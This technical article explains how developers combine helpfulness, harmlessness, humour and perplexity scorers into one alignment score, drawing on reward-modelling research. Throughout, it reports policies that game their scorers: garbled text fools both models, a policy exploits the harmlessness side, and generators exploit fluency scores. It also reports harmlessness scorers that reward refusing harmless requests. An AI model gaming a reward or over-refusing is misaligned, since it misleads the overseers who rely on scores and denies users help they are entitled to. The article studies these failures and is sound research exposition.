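# Combining several reward models into one alignment score for generated text

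## What a combined alignment score is

A combined alignment score is a single number for how well a machine-written text meets several standards. The developers of a language model may want its answers to be helpful, harmless and honest, and they can train a separate scorer for each. An aggregation rule, which is a formula such as a weighted sum, then combines the scores into one. Some developers add a reference term to the formula, such as a measure of how likely the text is under the original language model. They can use the combined score to sort thousands of answers, or to train a model towards better ones, without a person reading each answer.

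The goal of alignment has no precise definition, so there is no obvious principle for combining the scores from several reward models, as Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. Any rule for combining them therefore includes a decision about what counts as a good answer, whether or not its designer made that decision on purpose.

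### Reward models

The scorers are reward models, each of which takes a prompt and a response and returns one number for how good the response is. In *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) describe this number as tracking "some aspects of" the quality of the text.

Most reward models are language models with a small alteration. In the standard construction, described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a developer attaches a small linear layer to an existing language model. The layer takes as input the model's internal representation at the last token of the response (a token is a word or a piece of one) and outputs a single number.

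The training data are comparisons. People, or an automated judge standing in for them, look at two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952, connects these choices to scores:

p(y₁ preferred to y₂) = sigmoid( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, r is the reward model's score, and sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three points gives 0.95. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log sigmoid(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over all pairs.

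The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every score would leave every predicted preference unchanged, so a score of zero has no meaning of its own. Wang and colleagues note that the shift can vary from prompt to prompt without affecting the fit. A score of 2.0 may therefore represent quite different quality on different prompts.

A value-specific reward model judges only one value, usually because of the data it was trained on. Wang and colleagues used two public datasets from the AI company Anthropic, with about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They trained a separate small reward model on half of each dataset and kept the other half for a later stage. Written instructions can also restrict a scorer to one value. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) includes two sets of instructions for a language model that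 rates answers from 1 to 10. The helpfulness instructions limit a refusal to a 1 or 2, however responsible it is. The harmlessness instructions leave usefulness out of the rating, and a refusal of a harmful request usually rates high. The same answer can therefore score near the bottom of one scale and near the top of the other when both scorers are working as intended.

Developers can also mix the values earlier, by training one reward model on both kinds of comparison, but the mixing is then hard to inspect because it happens in the training data. Wang and colleagues report that when Anthropic's researchers tried this in 2022, the model they trained against the mixed scorer learned to exploit its harmlessness side, and they had to raise the share of helpfulness data to correct it. With separate scorers, a designer can see which value a response fails on and can change the aggregation rule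 without retraining the scorers.

### Pushing a model towards higher scores

The policy is the language model that the score trains or whose outputs it ranks. The base model is a frozen copy of the policy from before any training on rewards, kept for comparison. Elsewhere, "base model" often means a model that has only had its first training on raw text. Lambert calls the frozen copy the reference model and notes that it has usually been through instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer questions instead of just continuing the text.

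Maximising the average score is the simplest training goal, but it works badly because a reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement. Under enough optimisation pressure, a policy drifts into text that the reward model overrates. The symptoms Lambert lists include repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that reads well but ends in a badly wrong answer. This is called over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure levels off or falls. It differs from ordinary overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but poorly on new ones by the same measure. An over-optimised policy does get better at the measure, but the measure is a flawed guide to quality.

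The usual defence is to charge the policy for moving away from the base model. Training then maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy, π₀ is the base model, and the average runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The KL divergence is the average of log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) over those same responses. It equals zero when the two models give identical probabilities, and it grows large when the policy often produces text that the base model would hardly ever write. The number β sets the price of moving: a large β keeps the policy close to home, and a small one lets it chase the score.

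This objective has an exact solution, which Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, derive in a few lines. The ideal policy is

π′(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. To see why, move the reward inside the logarithm. The whole objective, for a given prompt, becomes −β times the KL divergence between π and π′, plus a constant. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions agree, so the maximum sits at π = π′.

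The ideal policy is the base model with every response reweighted by an exponential of its score. With β = 1, a one-point lead multiplies a response's odds against a rival by about 2.7, and with β = 0.5, by about 7.4. Real training algorithms only approximate this solution, but the formula shows that a modest error in the score can strongly affect the result.

Best-of-n requires no training. A developer draws n responses to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. Each answer takes more computation because the policy has to write n responses to deliver one. A larger n optimises the score more strongly, much as a smaller β does, though Lambert reports that reinforcement learning typically moves a policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n does. Wang and colleagues tried values of n up to 191 alongside full training. Including best-of-n is useful because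 it involves no complicated optimisation, so a bad outcome points to the score itself. Rejection sampling, a closely related method, fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring responses.

### Three uses, with different demands

A combined score can rank responses to one prompt, serve as a training signal, or compare whole models. A score that works well for one of these uses may work poorly for another.

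Ranking depends only on the order of the combined scores, so any transformation that preserves this order, such as doubling the combined score or taking its exponential, leaves the winner of a best-of-n draw unchanged. Transforming one of the separate scores before adding them can change the winner. For example, doubling only the harmlessness score can put a different response on top, even though each reward model still ranks the responses as before.

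For a training signal, the size of each gap matters too, since the reweighting above is exponential in the score. Malik and colleagues test one side of this with prompts that have several equally correct answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the spread among the correct answers should be smaller than the gap between them and the wrong ones. A model that arbitrarily scored "red" far above the other colours would teach the policy to say little else. Their results also suggest that a reward model with high benchmark accuracy won't always train a policy well. Accuracy on their benchmark correlated well with best-of-n performance, but reinforcement learning results could drop sharply when the reward model came from a different model family than the policy.

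Comparing whole models means averaging scores over many prompts. *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025), for example, compares four versions of OPT-350M, a small language model: the original, one fine-tuned on sample answers, one trained directly on preference pairs, and one trained both ways. A publicly available reward model scored the responses of all four. The arbitrary shifts between prompts cancel if every model answers the same prompts. Otherwise, part of the gap between two averages may come from the prompts.

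Researchers outside reinforcement learning have long built scorers for this last purpose, which they call evaluation metrics. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that the two fields do nearly the same work, since both score the quality of generated text. He found that fewer than 10% of the papers they cite are from the other field, and he blames this separation for duplicated terminology and repeated mistakes.

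The overlap is limited, though, because a score is a poor measure of a policy that was trained against it. Any flaw in the score that training exploited will look like an improvement. Wang and colleagues therefore evaluated their trained models with a larger reward model kept out of training. This model was trained on the same preference data, so it could share some of the original scorer's flaws, and they also used a separate language model as a second judge.

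### Different values, or one value several times

Several reward models can also form an ensemble, in which every model judges the same value and the designer averages their scores to reduce error. Xiao and Zhu discuss both cases under one heading and use the same formula for both, a weighted sum. The methods they give for obtaining several reward models include training on different subsets of the data, which yields an ensemble, and training for different aspects of a good answer, such as factual accuracy and completeness.

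Disagreement between scorers means different things depending on whether they measure the same value or different values, though the arithmetic for combining them may be identical. If two harmlessness scorers disagree about a response, at least one of them is wrong, and an average is a sensible guess. If a helpfulness scorer and a harmlessness scorer disagree about a refusal, both may be right. Averaging their scores then sets how much a gain in one value offsets a loss in the other, rather than giving a better estimate of either. A designer can do both, first averaging the scorers for each value and then combining the results across values.

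### The order of the work

Building a combined score takes six steps.

1. Choose the scorers: decide which values count, and find or train a reward model for each.
2. Add a reference, such as the text's perplexity under the base model, which is low for text that the model would expect.
3. Rescale the scores, so that a point of helpfulness and a point of harmlessness are comparable amounts.
4. Combine the numbers with an aggregation rule.
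5. Use the result to rank responses, train a policy or compare models.
6. Test whether high scores still go with good text.

In practice, designers often return to the scorers or the rescaling after a failed test. A rule that ranks five responses sensibly may also need changing once a policy starts to train against it.

### Five responses to one prompt

An invented example shows what goes wrong when someone skips most of these steps. Suppose a policy has produced five responses to a prompt where the most direct answer would do some harm. Each response has a score from each of two reward models and a perplexity under the base model. The last column is the sum of the two reward-model scores.

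| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Base-model perplexity | Raw sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, helpful but harmful | 3.0 | −1.5 | 11 | 1.5 |
| B, balanced | 1.8 | 1.5 | 12 | 3.3 |
| C, a refusal | −1.0 | 4.5 | 6 | 3.5 |
| D, garbled text that fools both scorers | 3.5 | 3.0 | 180 | 6.5 |
| E, cautious | 0.4 | 2.3 | 10 | 2.7 |

For comparison, the base model's responses have a mean and median helpfulness of 1.0 (standard deviation 1.0), a mean and median harmlessness of 0.5 (standard deviation 2.0), and a median perplexity of 12.

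The Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference between two responses' individual scores into the chance that a judge would prefer one to the other. A's 1.2-point lead on helpfulness corresponds to a 77% chance that a judge of helpfulness would pick A, and B's 3.0-point lead on harmlessness corresponds to a 95% chance that a judge of harmlessness would pick B. Both probabilities seem reasonable for the responses described.

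The sums instead put the garbled text first with 6.5, almost twice the score of the refusal, which comes second with 3.5. The balanced answer, which most people would presumably choose, scores 0.2 less than the refusal. Best-of-n on these five would deliver the garbled text to the user. The later steps, from the reference to the aggregation rule, explain how the garbled text and the refusal scored highest.

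## Choosing the values and the models that score them

In the five-response example, both scorers scored garbled text highly. To build a scorer, a developer turns a word such as "harmless" into judgements about particular texts. These can be choices between two responses, ratings on a scale, yes-or-no labels, or a written description that a language model applies. The scorer then measures whatever separated good from bad in those judgements, which may be much narrower than what the word means.

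### Four forms of scorer

| Form | What it needs | What its number means |
|---|---|---|
| A separate reward model for each value | Comparisons on that value, often tens of thousands | Only the gap between two responses to one prompt has a meaning |
| One model with a head for each value | Ratings of each response on every value | A predicted rating on the annotators' scale |
| A classifier | Texts with a yes-or-no label | An estimated probability that the text has the property |
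| A language-model judge | Written criteria and a capable model | A rating on the scale in the instructions |

Many researchers reuse a published reward model instead of training one. Ray2333, a developer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, trained GPT-2 large, a small and old language model, on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. The resulting reward model had about 27,500 downloads in one month, and Rewards-in-Context, a 2024 project on aligning a model to several values, used it as a scorer. Ray2333 also trained GPT-2 large on the harmlessness comparisons to make *gpt2 large harmless reward model*. The helpfulness model agrees with the recorded choice on 72.6% of test pairs and the harmlessness model on 73.7%, where guessing would give 50%.

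A model with several heads has one network that reads the text and a small output layer for each value, so a single pass gives all the scores. The data are harder to get, because somebody has to rate every response on every attribute. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, describe a choice between good but scarce human ratings and plentiful but less reliable ratings from a language model. Of the two datasets they use, HelpSteer2 has about 20,000 human-rated samples and UltraFeedback has 240,000 rated by GPT.

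The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes the two-stage training of ArmoRM, a multi-head reward model. Its developers first trained the heads by regression, minimising the squared difference between predicted and recorded ratings. They then froze the network and used Bradley-Terry comparisons to train another layer that sets each head's weight.

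Reward models may also learn better from ratings than from comparisons. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) tests both kinds of training data on the same HelpSteer2 responses, which annotators had both rated and compared. Models trained on ratings did much better. Some of the gap may arise because the comparison data leave out pairs that annotators could not tell apart. Earlier work had found little difference between the two in models of about 70 billion parameters.

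A language-model judge needs no preference data of its own. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2024) tested judges and trained reward models on more than 18,000 pairs and reported results separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4o came first overall, with 81.5% on helpfulness and 81.4% on harmlessness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best on helpfulness, at 83.8%, but scored 76.4% on harmlessness, behind the trained reward model Starling-RM-34B at 79.5%. These models are old now, but the uneven results are a good reason to choose the scorer for each value separately.

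The benchmark may overstate the judges' accuracy. GPT-4 supplied the labels, and it agreed with human annotators on only 75% to 78% of a sample of pairs. The judges also saw both responses and picked one, but a combined score needs each response scored on its own. If a judge instead rates each response from 1 to 10, good responses will often tie because there are only ten possible values. A judge given several written criteria returns several answers, which must themselves be combined.

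### A joke detector as a humour scorer

Developers tend to use classifiers to score values that have no preference data, and humour is a common example. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) includes it among its objectives, with helpfulness and harmlessness. One classifier that papers reuse is *humor-no-humor*, a version of the small language model DistilBERT fine-tuned to tell jokes from other text. Its F1 score, which combines the share of jokes it detects with the share of its detections that are correct, is 0.954 out of 1. The model's documentation describes the training data only as "a joke/no-joke dataset", but the training log lists 1,677 steps of 16 texts per pass, which implies about 27,000 examples. *DistilBERT-based Joke Detection* (VitalContribution) gives more detail about a similar model,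 whose dataset has 200,000 short texts, half of them humorous, drawn mainly from two joke forums on Reddit.

Such a model estimates whether a short text is a joke. A designer scoring an assistant presumably wants to know how funny an answer is and whether the humour suits the question, which is much harder to estimate. *humor roberta large* is a larger model trained on about 339,000 Reddit jokes to predict how many upvotes each received. Its predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.43 with the real votes, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Upvotes are a noisy measure of how funny a joke is, which probably explains some of the shortfall.

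An assistant's answers also differ from the short jokes used to train a joke detector. An answer might contain four paragraphs of tax advice and one dry aside, and the detector's training data contains little text like that. The most reliable way to raise the score is probably to write something shaped like a Reddit joke, so best-of-n would favour answers that digress to tell one. A designer may be able to use a joke detector to check whether an answer contains a joke, but has little reason to treat a higher score as a sign of a funnier answer.

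### Helpfulness and harmlessness on each other's tests

A harmlessness scorer's name can be misleading in the same way. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 reward models on Anthropic's comparisons. They started with six small language models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, and trained each on helpfulness data, harmlessness data and both together, with three random seeds each time. The table shows the average percentage of pairs that each kind of reward model ranked correctly on five outside tests.

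| Test | Harmlessness only | Helpfulness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests, refusal is right | 95.8 | 0.2 | 41.6 |
| XSTest, refusal is right | 98.7 | 11.5 | 86.1 |
| XSTest, harmless request with alarming words, answering is right | 5.8 | 91.4 | 63.9 |
| AlpacaEval Easy, ordinary instructions | 17.8 | 87.4 | 88.4 |
| LLMBar Neighbor, wrong answer fits a similar prompt | 74.3 | 23.5 | 21.4 |

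Guessing would give 50% on each of these tests, so scores of 0.2% and 5.8% mean that a scorer ranked nearly every pair backwards. The harmlessness models almost always ranked the refusal first, whether or not the request was dangerous, so on these tests they worked as refusal detectors. The five-response example fits this pattern, since the refusal scored 4.5 for harmlessness and the balanced answer scored 1.5.

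Tanwar and Atanasova read the LLMBar result as a sign that harmlessness training makes a scorer more robust to answers that only look helpful. The AlpacaEval result suggests instead that the scorer tends to favour the less forthcoming answer, which would make it do well on tests designed to penalise superficial helpfulness and badly on ordinary ones.

Joint training reduced accuracy. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the single-value models averaged 71.2% for helpfulness and 71.8% for harmlessness, while the jointly trained models averaged 67.3% on the mixture, about four points lower. In the SmolLM2 family, the gap shrank from 6.1 points at 135 million parameters to 1.0 at 1.7 billion, though the GPT-2 models had no such trend. The gap may nearly disappear in the much larger reward models that developers now use, but this experiment isn't enough to establish that.

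The jointly trained models also ranked 75% of pairs correctly, averaged over the two halves of XSTest, against 52% for the specialist harmlessness models and 51% for the specialist helpfulness models. Tanwar and Atanasova emphasise that, of the items at least one specialist got right, the joint models got only 57% right on helpfulness tests and 62% on harmlessness tests. I think this overstates the loss, because when two specialists rank pairs in opposite orders, one of them will be right about almost every pair.

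The researchers also identified the neurons most active on each value. The helpfulness and harmlessness sets overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for random sets. Switching off the shared neurons in a joint model lowered its scores by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests, while switching off the unshared ones lowered them by about a point or less. When the researchers copied the shared neurons' activations from each specialist model into the joint model, the two sets of activations tended to move its harmlessness results in opposite directions. The effect on helpfulness tests was close to zero, so the evidence for a conflict inside the network is stronger for harmlessness than for helpfulness.

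Separate scorers don't need joint training, but the aggregation rule then determines when a refusal scores higher than an answer. The rule gets this right only if the scores differ by the right amounts. For example, the harmlessness model's gap between refusing and answering must be wider for dangerous requests than for innocent ones. Accuracy doesn't measure the size of this gap, so a designer has to check it separately. The correlation between the two scores also matters once a policy is trained on their sum.

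### Training on comparisons and ratings together

Joint training worked better in experiments by Zhang and colleagues (ICLR 2026). Their method, SMORM, puts two heads on one network. One head outputs a single Bradley-Terry score s, and the other outputs a list m of scores for attributes such as correctness, coherence and verbosity. Training minimises the usual Bradley-Terry loss on the comparisons plus the mean squared error between m and the recorded ratings.

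The two datasets don't need to share any prompts or responses, so a developer can add a small set of ratings to a large set of comparisons. The finished model can use the first head alone, the mean of the attribute heads, or the average of both.

With Gemma 2B as the network and 40,000 comparisons, the first head's accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.0% on RewardBench, which predates the benchmark by Malik and colleagues. With Mistral 7B, the attribute heads' accuracy rose from 66.0% to 79.9%. After further training to weight the attributes, the 7B model scored 89.0%, against 88.8% for a 70B model that learned from the same ratings. The two are effectively tied, though the paper presents the result as a win over a model ten times the size.

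The researchers also tested the scorers under optimisation, on prompts from a different source than the training data, using a larger reward model in place of human judgement. With Gemma 2B, the joint model performed best in both best-of-n, with n up to 405, and reinforcement learning. Averaging two separately trained models, one for comparisons and one for ratings, did worse in best-of-n than the comparison model alone. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the weak rating model, which suggests that adding a poor scorer to a good one can make results worse. With the stronger Mistral 7B, even the ordinary reward model showed no clear over-optimisation, though the joint model still performed best.

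They offer a theorem to explain why the first head does nearly as well alone:

average attribute score ≥ c · s − ε

A high overall score then guarantees a certain average quality across the attributes. The theorem assumes bounded features, well-behaved covariances, heads trained to their optimum, and attribute ratings that on the whole rise with the preference score. The guarantee is weak if ε is large, and it covers only the average, so one attribute can still score very low.

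The assumption about ratings is probably the main reason to be cautious about helpfulness and harmlessness. Correctness and coherence usually rise with preference, while the single-value scorers above often ranked the same pairs in opposite orders. The architecture also differs, since Tanwar and Atanasova's joint models had one head for everything. Neither experiment put separate helpfulness and harmlessness heads on a shared network, so it is unclear how much of the conflict separate heads would remove.

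### Values without a scorer

Any list of values leaves something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses an optimiser that maximises a proxy covering only some of the attributes people care about. In the model, true utility rises with every attribute, but the attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a floor below which it can't fall.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles at some point, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the optimiser could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher proxy score.

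The second theorem gives the conditions under which this is bad overall. Roughly, states of the world too far in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, as happens when each attribute has diminishing returns. Full optimisation then leaves utility below any given level if the minimum value of an omitted attribute is low enough.

Their example is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of all four, while the proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality. The sum of the four squared values can't exceed 100. The table shows one possible path, with a starting point chosen to give round numbers, and values can't fall below zero.

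| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimisation helps at first because the feed starts with too little revenue and engagement. Past the midpoint it lowers utility, and gaining the last 1% of proxy score reduces it by almost two points.

A policy trained on helpfulness and harmlessness could lose honesty or brevity in the same way, if either lowers the helpfulness or harmlessness scores. But the theorem describes the limit of optimization, and a KL penalty normally stops training well before that point. Honesty and helpfulness also often improve together. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest holding the omitted attributes at their starting levels, or letting the designer revise the proxy as conditions change. The KL penalty is a crude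 version of the first remedy, since it discourages change in every attribute, including those nobody thought to score.

Adding a scorer for every desirable feature can backfire when some features are only means to an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a proxy that gives a small reward to something useful only as a step towards the real goal. Reaching that goal requires the agent to spend a long time away from the intermediate step, so the policy with the highest average proxy reward stays there instead. This model describes an agent acting over many steps, so it doesn't directly apply to single responses. But in a long conversation, a scorer that rewards clarifying questions could plausibly produce a policy that keeps asking and never answers.

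### Checks on each scorer before combining

The first thing to check is how accurately a scorer judges its own value, using test pairs that include cases where the obvious shortcut fails. For harmlessness, the pairs should include innocent requests as well as dangerous ones. A scorer meant for best-of-n should also be tested on several candidates at once. If it ranks 80% of pairs correctly and its errors are independent, it will place the best response above three rivals only about 51% of the time. Zhou and colleagues found similar drops. On harmlessness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 76.4% on pairs to 51.8% when it had to pick the best response over every rival.

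The next check is how each scorer handles text unlike its training data. Ray2333 tells users to keep the dialogue format of Anthropic's dataset, but a scorer given another format will still return a number without raising an error. Useful test inputs include shuffled sentences, answers to the wrong prompt, other languages, and a stock refusal paired with each of a hundred ordinary questions. If garbled text scores well, as response D did, optimising for the score is likely to produce such text.

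To test whether a model rewards length, a designer can add a redundant paragraph to good responses and see how the scores change, then repeat the accuracy test on pairs of similar length. Passing these tests doesn't rule out other shortcuts. When Zhang and colleagues tested ODIN, an earlier method that separates length from quality, true quality, as measured by their larger reward model, still fell during reinforcement learning. Long answers can also exceed a scorer's input limit. The upvote model *humor roberta large* has a limit of 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words, so a joke in the third paragraph may have no effect on its score.

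## Using the base model's perplexity as a reference

A designer can catch garbled text, such as response D in the five-response example, by checking how probable it is under the base model. The usual measure is perplexity. For a response of T tokens w₁ to w_T,

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) · Σ log p(w_t | prompt, w₁, …, w_{t−1}) )

where p is the probability that the model gives each token after the prompt and the tokens before it. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of "The cat sat down" probabilities of 0.2, 0.05, 0.5 and 0.2. Their product is 0.001, and the negative natural logarithm of that is 6.91. Dividing by four gives 1.73, the log-perplexity, and its exponential is a perplexity of 5.6. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been picking among 5.6 equally likely tokens at each step. If the sentence ended in "sideways", with a probability of 0.002, its perplexity would be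 17.8.

To interpret a perplexity of 17.8, a designer needs to know what is typical for the base model. The excess log-perplexity is the log-perplexity of a response minus the typical value for the base model's own responses. An excess of zero means the response is about as predictable as the base model's usual output, and a response with twice the typical perplexity has an excess of 0.69. The excess is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

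Designers use perplexity to score fluency, monitor how far a policy has drifted from the base model, and filter out garbled text. It works best for filtering and worst for measuring drift.

### Why low perplexity doesn't mean little drift

It seems natural to assume that text with low perplexity under a model is close to what that model would write. *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* (2022), for example, takes low perplexity as a sign that the output has not diverged from GPT-2's distribution. A short derivation shows why this can fail. For any response y to a prompt x,

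−log π₀(y | x) = −log π(y | x) + [ log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) ]

where π is again the policy and π₀ the base model. Now average both sides over the policy's own responses. The first term on the right becomes the policy's entropy H(π), which measures how varied its responses are, and the bracket becomes the KL divergence:

expected negative log-probability under π₀ = H(π) + KL(π ‖ π₀)

Perplexity depends on the sum of the policy's entropy and its KL divergence from the base model, so it can fall while the divergence grows, as long as entropy falls by more. Suppose the base model writes 20-token responses with an expected negative log-probability of 40 nats per response. The table compares it with two policies that have each collapsed onto a single response.

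| Policy | Entropy (nats) | KL (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base model itself | 40 | 0 | 7.4 |
| Always the same 20 tokens, base log-probability −20 | 0 | 20 | 2.7 |
| Always the same 20 tokens, base log-probability −40 | 0 | 40 | 7.4 |

The policy with a perplexity of 2.7 looks safer than the base model on this measure, even though it gives every user the same answer. The policy in the last row has drifted twice as far, but its excess log-perplexity is zero.

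The identity also shows why a perplexity penalty can't replace the KL penalty in the training objective. The KL penalty subtracts β for each nat of improbability under the base model and adds β for each nat of the policy's entropy. A perplexity penalty keeps only the first term, so nothing in the objective rewards variety, and the best policy is to always give the single response with the highest reward after the penalty.

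To measure drift, a developer therefore needs the policy's probabilities as well as the base model's. The simplest estimate of the KL divergence averages log π − log π₀ over sampled responses. Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, call this estimate very rough. It can also be negative, which a true KL divergence never is. They instead compare the two models' full next-token distributions at every position, which gives a less noisy estimate with almost no extra computation.

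Staying close to the base model also has a drawback, because the base model is a reference for ordinary text, including ordinary bad text. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that if the base model sometimes produces bad outputs, so does the policy that best balances reward against KL divergence from the base model. Making those outputs even rarer would lower the objective.

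### Perplexity in older summary scores

Researchers rewriting text in another style faced the problem of combining scores years before it became common in alignment. Pang and Gimpel (2018), in *Unsupervised Evaluation Metrics and Learning Criteria for Non-Parallel Textual Transfer*, scored rewritten sentences on three measures: whether a classifier recognised the new style (Acc), how similar the meaning was to the original (Sim), and perplexity (PP). Style accuracy alone had failed badly. It was highest around the time, early in training, when one model turned a complaint about a restaurant host into "the food is the best and the food is the".

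Their summary score is

( [100·Acc − 63]₊ · [100·Sim − 71]₊ · min( [97 − PP]₊, [PP + 37]₊ ) )^(1/3)

where [z]₊ is z, or zero if z is negative. Any perplexity of 97 or more makes the whole score zero, so the last factor works as a gate at the high end. The factor peaks at a perplexity of 30 and then declines, because Pang and Gimpel had found that sentences with abnormally low perplexity were usually strings of common words without meaning. This penalty is mild: a perplexity of 10 costs about 11% of the score. Real sentences from their two datasets had perplexities of 27.4 and 40.8, so the formula in effect rewards text that is about as predictable as human writing.

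They fitted the score's four constants to human choices within 300 pairs of sentences, and report that the score agreed with human preferences on 86% of 300 pairs. These may be the same pairs, in which case the 86% somewhat overstates how well the score would do on new ones, though four constants leave little room for overfitting.

Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *Keep it Simple*, used perplexity in a training reward for a model that simplifies news paragraphs. Their fluency score is

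1 − ( L(original) − L(output) ) / 1.3, clipped to between 0 and 1

where L is the average log-probability per token. The difference in the brackets is an excess log-perplexity, with the original paragraph as the reference. An output with 3.7 times the original's perplexity scores zero, and an output at or below the original's perplexity scores one. Because of the clipping, the model gains nothing by becoming more predictable than its source. The researchers set the constant 1.3 so that simplifications by professional educators would score 0.9 on average.

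The reward multiplied this score by others for simplicity and for keeping the content. A version trained without any fluency score learned to chop sentences into fragments, such as "NASA's Curiosity rover. celebrated. A major milestone", because short sentences count as simple. The clipped score wasn't enough on its own, because a generator can learn to exploit the language model's weaknesses, for instance by altering capitalisation. Laban and colleagues therefore added a classifier trained to distinguish the generator's paragraphs from real ones, and retrained it as the generator changed.

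The choice between probabilities and log-probabilities also matters. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Controlled Text Generation* (Upadhyay, Sudhakar and Maheswaran, 2022) used each token's plain probability as a reward, with a weight of 0.5, alongside weights of 2.0 for style and 1.0 for content. Tokens with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.000001 then receive almost the same reward, though their log-probabilities differ by 9.2 nats. Such a reward mostly favors tokens that were nearly certain and hardly distinguishes an unusual word from a nonsensical one.

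### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Recent work more often reports perplexity as a separate metric than includes it in the reward. Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, generate a response in blocks and apply best-of-n to each one. On harmful questions put to a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, their method had an average reward of 0.23, against 0.21 for ordinary best-of-n. Perplexity under a separate language model fell from 34.8 to 10.7, which they present as a gain in fluency.

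Their other measures make that reading doubtful. The share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.77 to 0.70, so the text repeated itself more. The similarity between neighbouring sentences, which they use to measure coherence, fell from 0.41 to 0.32. At least part of the drop in perplexity probably reflects blander text.

*KnowRL* (2025) uses perplexity to filter training tasks. A language model writes its own tasks and earns a reward when its judgements about whether it can do them agree. The model began to write overly simple or overly complex tasks that made agreement easy, so the researchers added filters. One discards any task whose perplexity under the base model exceeds a fixed threshold, but this would not remove overly simple tasks. Others remove near-duplicates and tasks containing certain keywords.

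Very high perplexity is easier to interpret. In *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (2025), simplified scientific abstracts written by the small model Phi-3-mini had a GPT-2 perplexity above 600, compared with 16 for Llama-3's. The paper takes this as a sign of severe incoherence, and Phi-3-mini also did badly on the paper's other measures. Perplexity can flag garbled text without a correct version to compare against. But *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026), which covers how to measure whether a message keeps its meaning in transmission, recommends it only as a supporting measure, because a fluent sentence can still have the wrong meaning.

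### Predictable text and unusual text

Low perplexity means that text is predictable, which is easy to achieve without writing well. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, found that repeating a span of text lowers its perplexity because a language model quickly picks up the pattern. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) found the same effect in OLMo2-13B, a newer open language model. Of the continuations it compared, one made of repetitions and one with very simple vocabulary and structure had the lowest perplexities, while a well-formed sentence that used the word "carrot" to describe a sound had the highest.

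Human writing is often less predictable than a model's. *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026) tested models that rewrite machine-written text in a human style. The human reference text had a GPT-2 perplexity of 23.7, and output from two versions of BART, an older rewriting model, came close at 26.7 and 27.2. Mistral-7B's output scored 9.0, which the paper attributes mainly to overly smooth text, though more stereotyped sentence structure could explain part of it. A reward for low perplexity would have ranked Mistral-7B's output well above the human text.

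The same bias works against humour. *A Survey of Pun Generation* (2025) lists perplexity as the automatic measure of fluency for puns, but a pun depends on a word that the reader doesn't expect. A combined score with both a joke detector and a perplexity penalty would reward a policy for joking but penalize it for the surprising word. The policy would probably learn to produce very familiar jokes, because they satisfy the detector and have low perplexity.

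Researchers have proposed two repairs. The syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR), which *GenAug* (2020) uses as its main fluency measure, subtracts how rare each token is in general:

SLOR = (1/T) · ( log p(text) − Σ log p(token) )

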